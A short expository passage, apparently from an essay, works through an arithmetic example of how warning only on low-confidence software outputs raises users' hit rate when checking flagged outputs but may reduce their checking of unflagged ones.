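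More selective warnings would help. Suppose software makes 10 mistakes in 1,000 outputs. If all 1,000 carry a warning, a user who checks the flagged outputs finds a mistake 1% of the time. If only the 50 outputs with the lowest confidence scores carry a warning, and these include five of the mistakes, she finds a mistake 10% of the time and is more likely to keep checking. But she may check the other 950 outputs, which contain the other five mistakes, less than she would have if there had never been any warnings.
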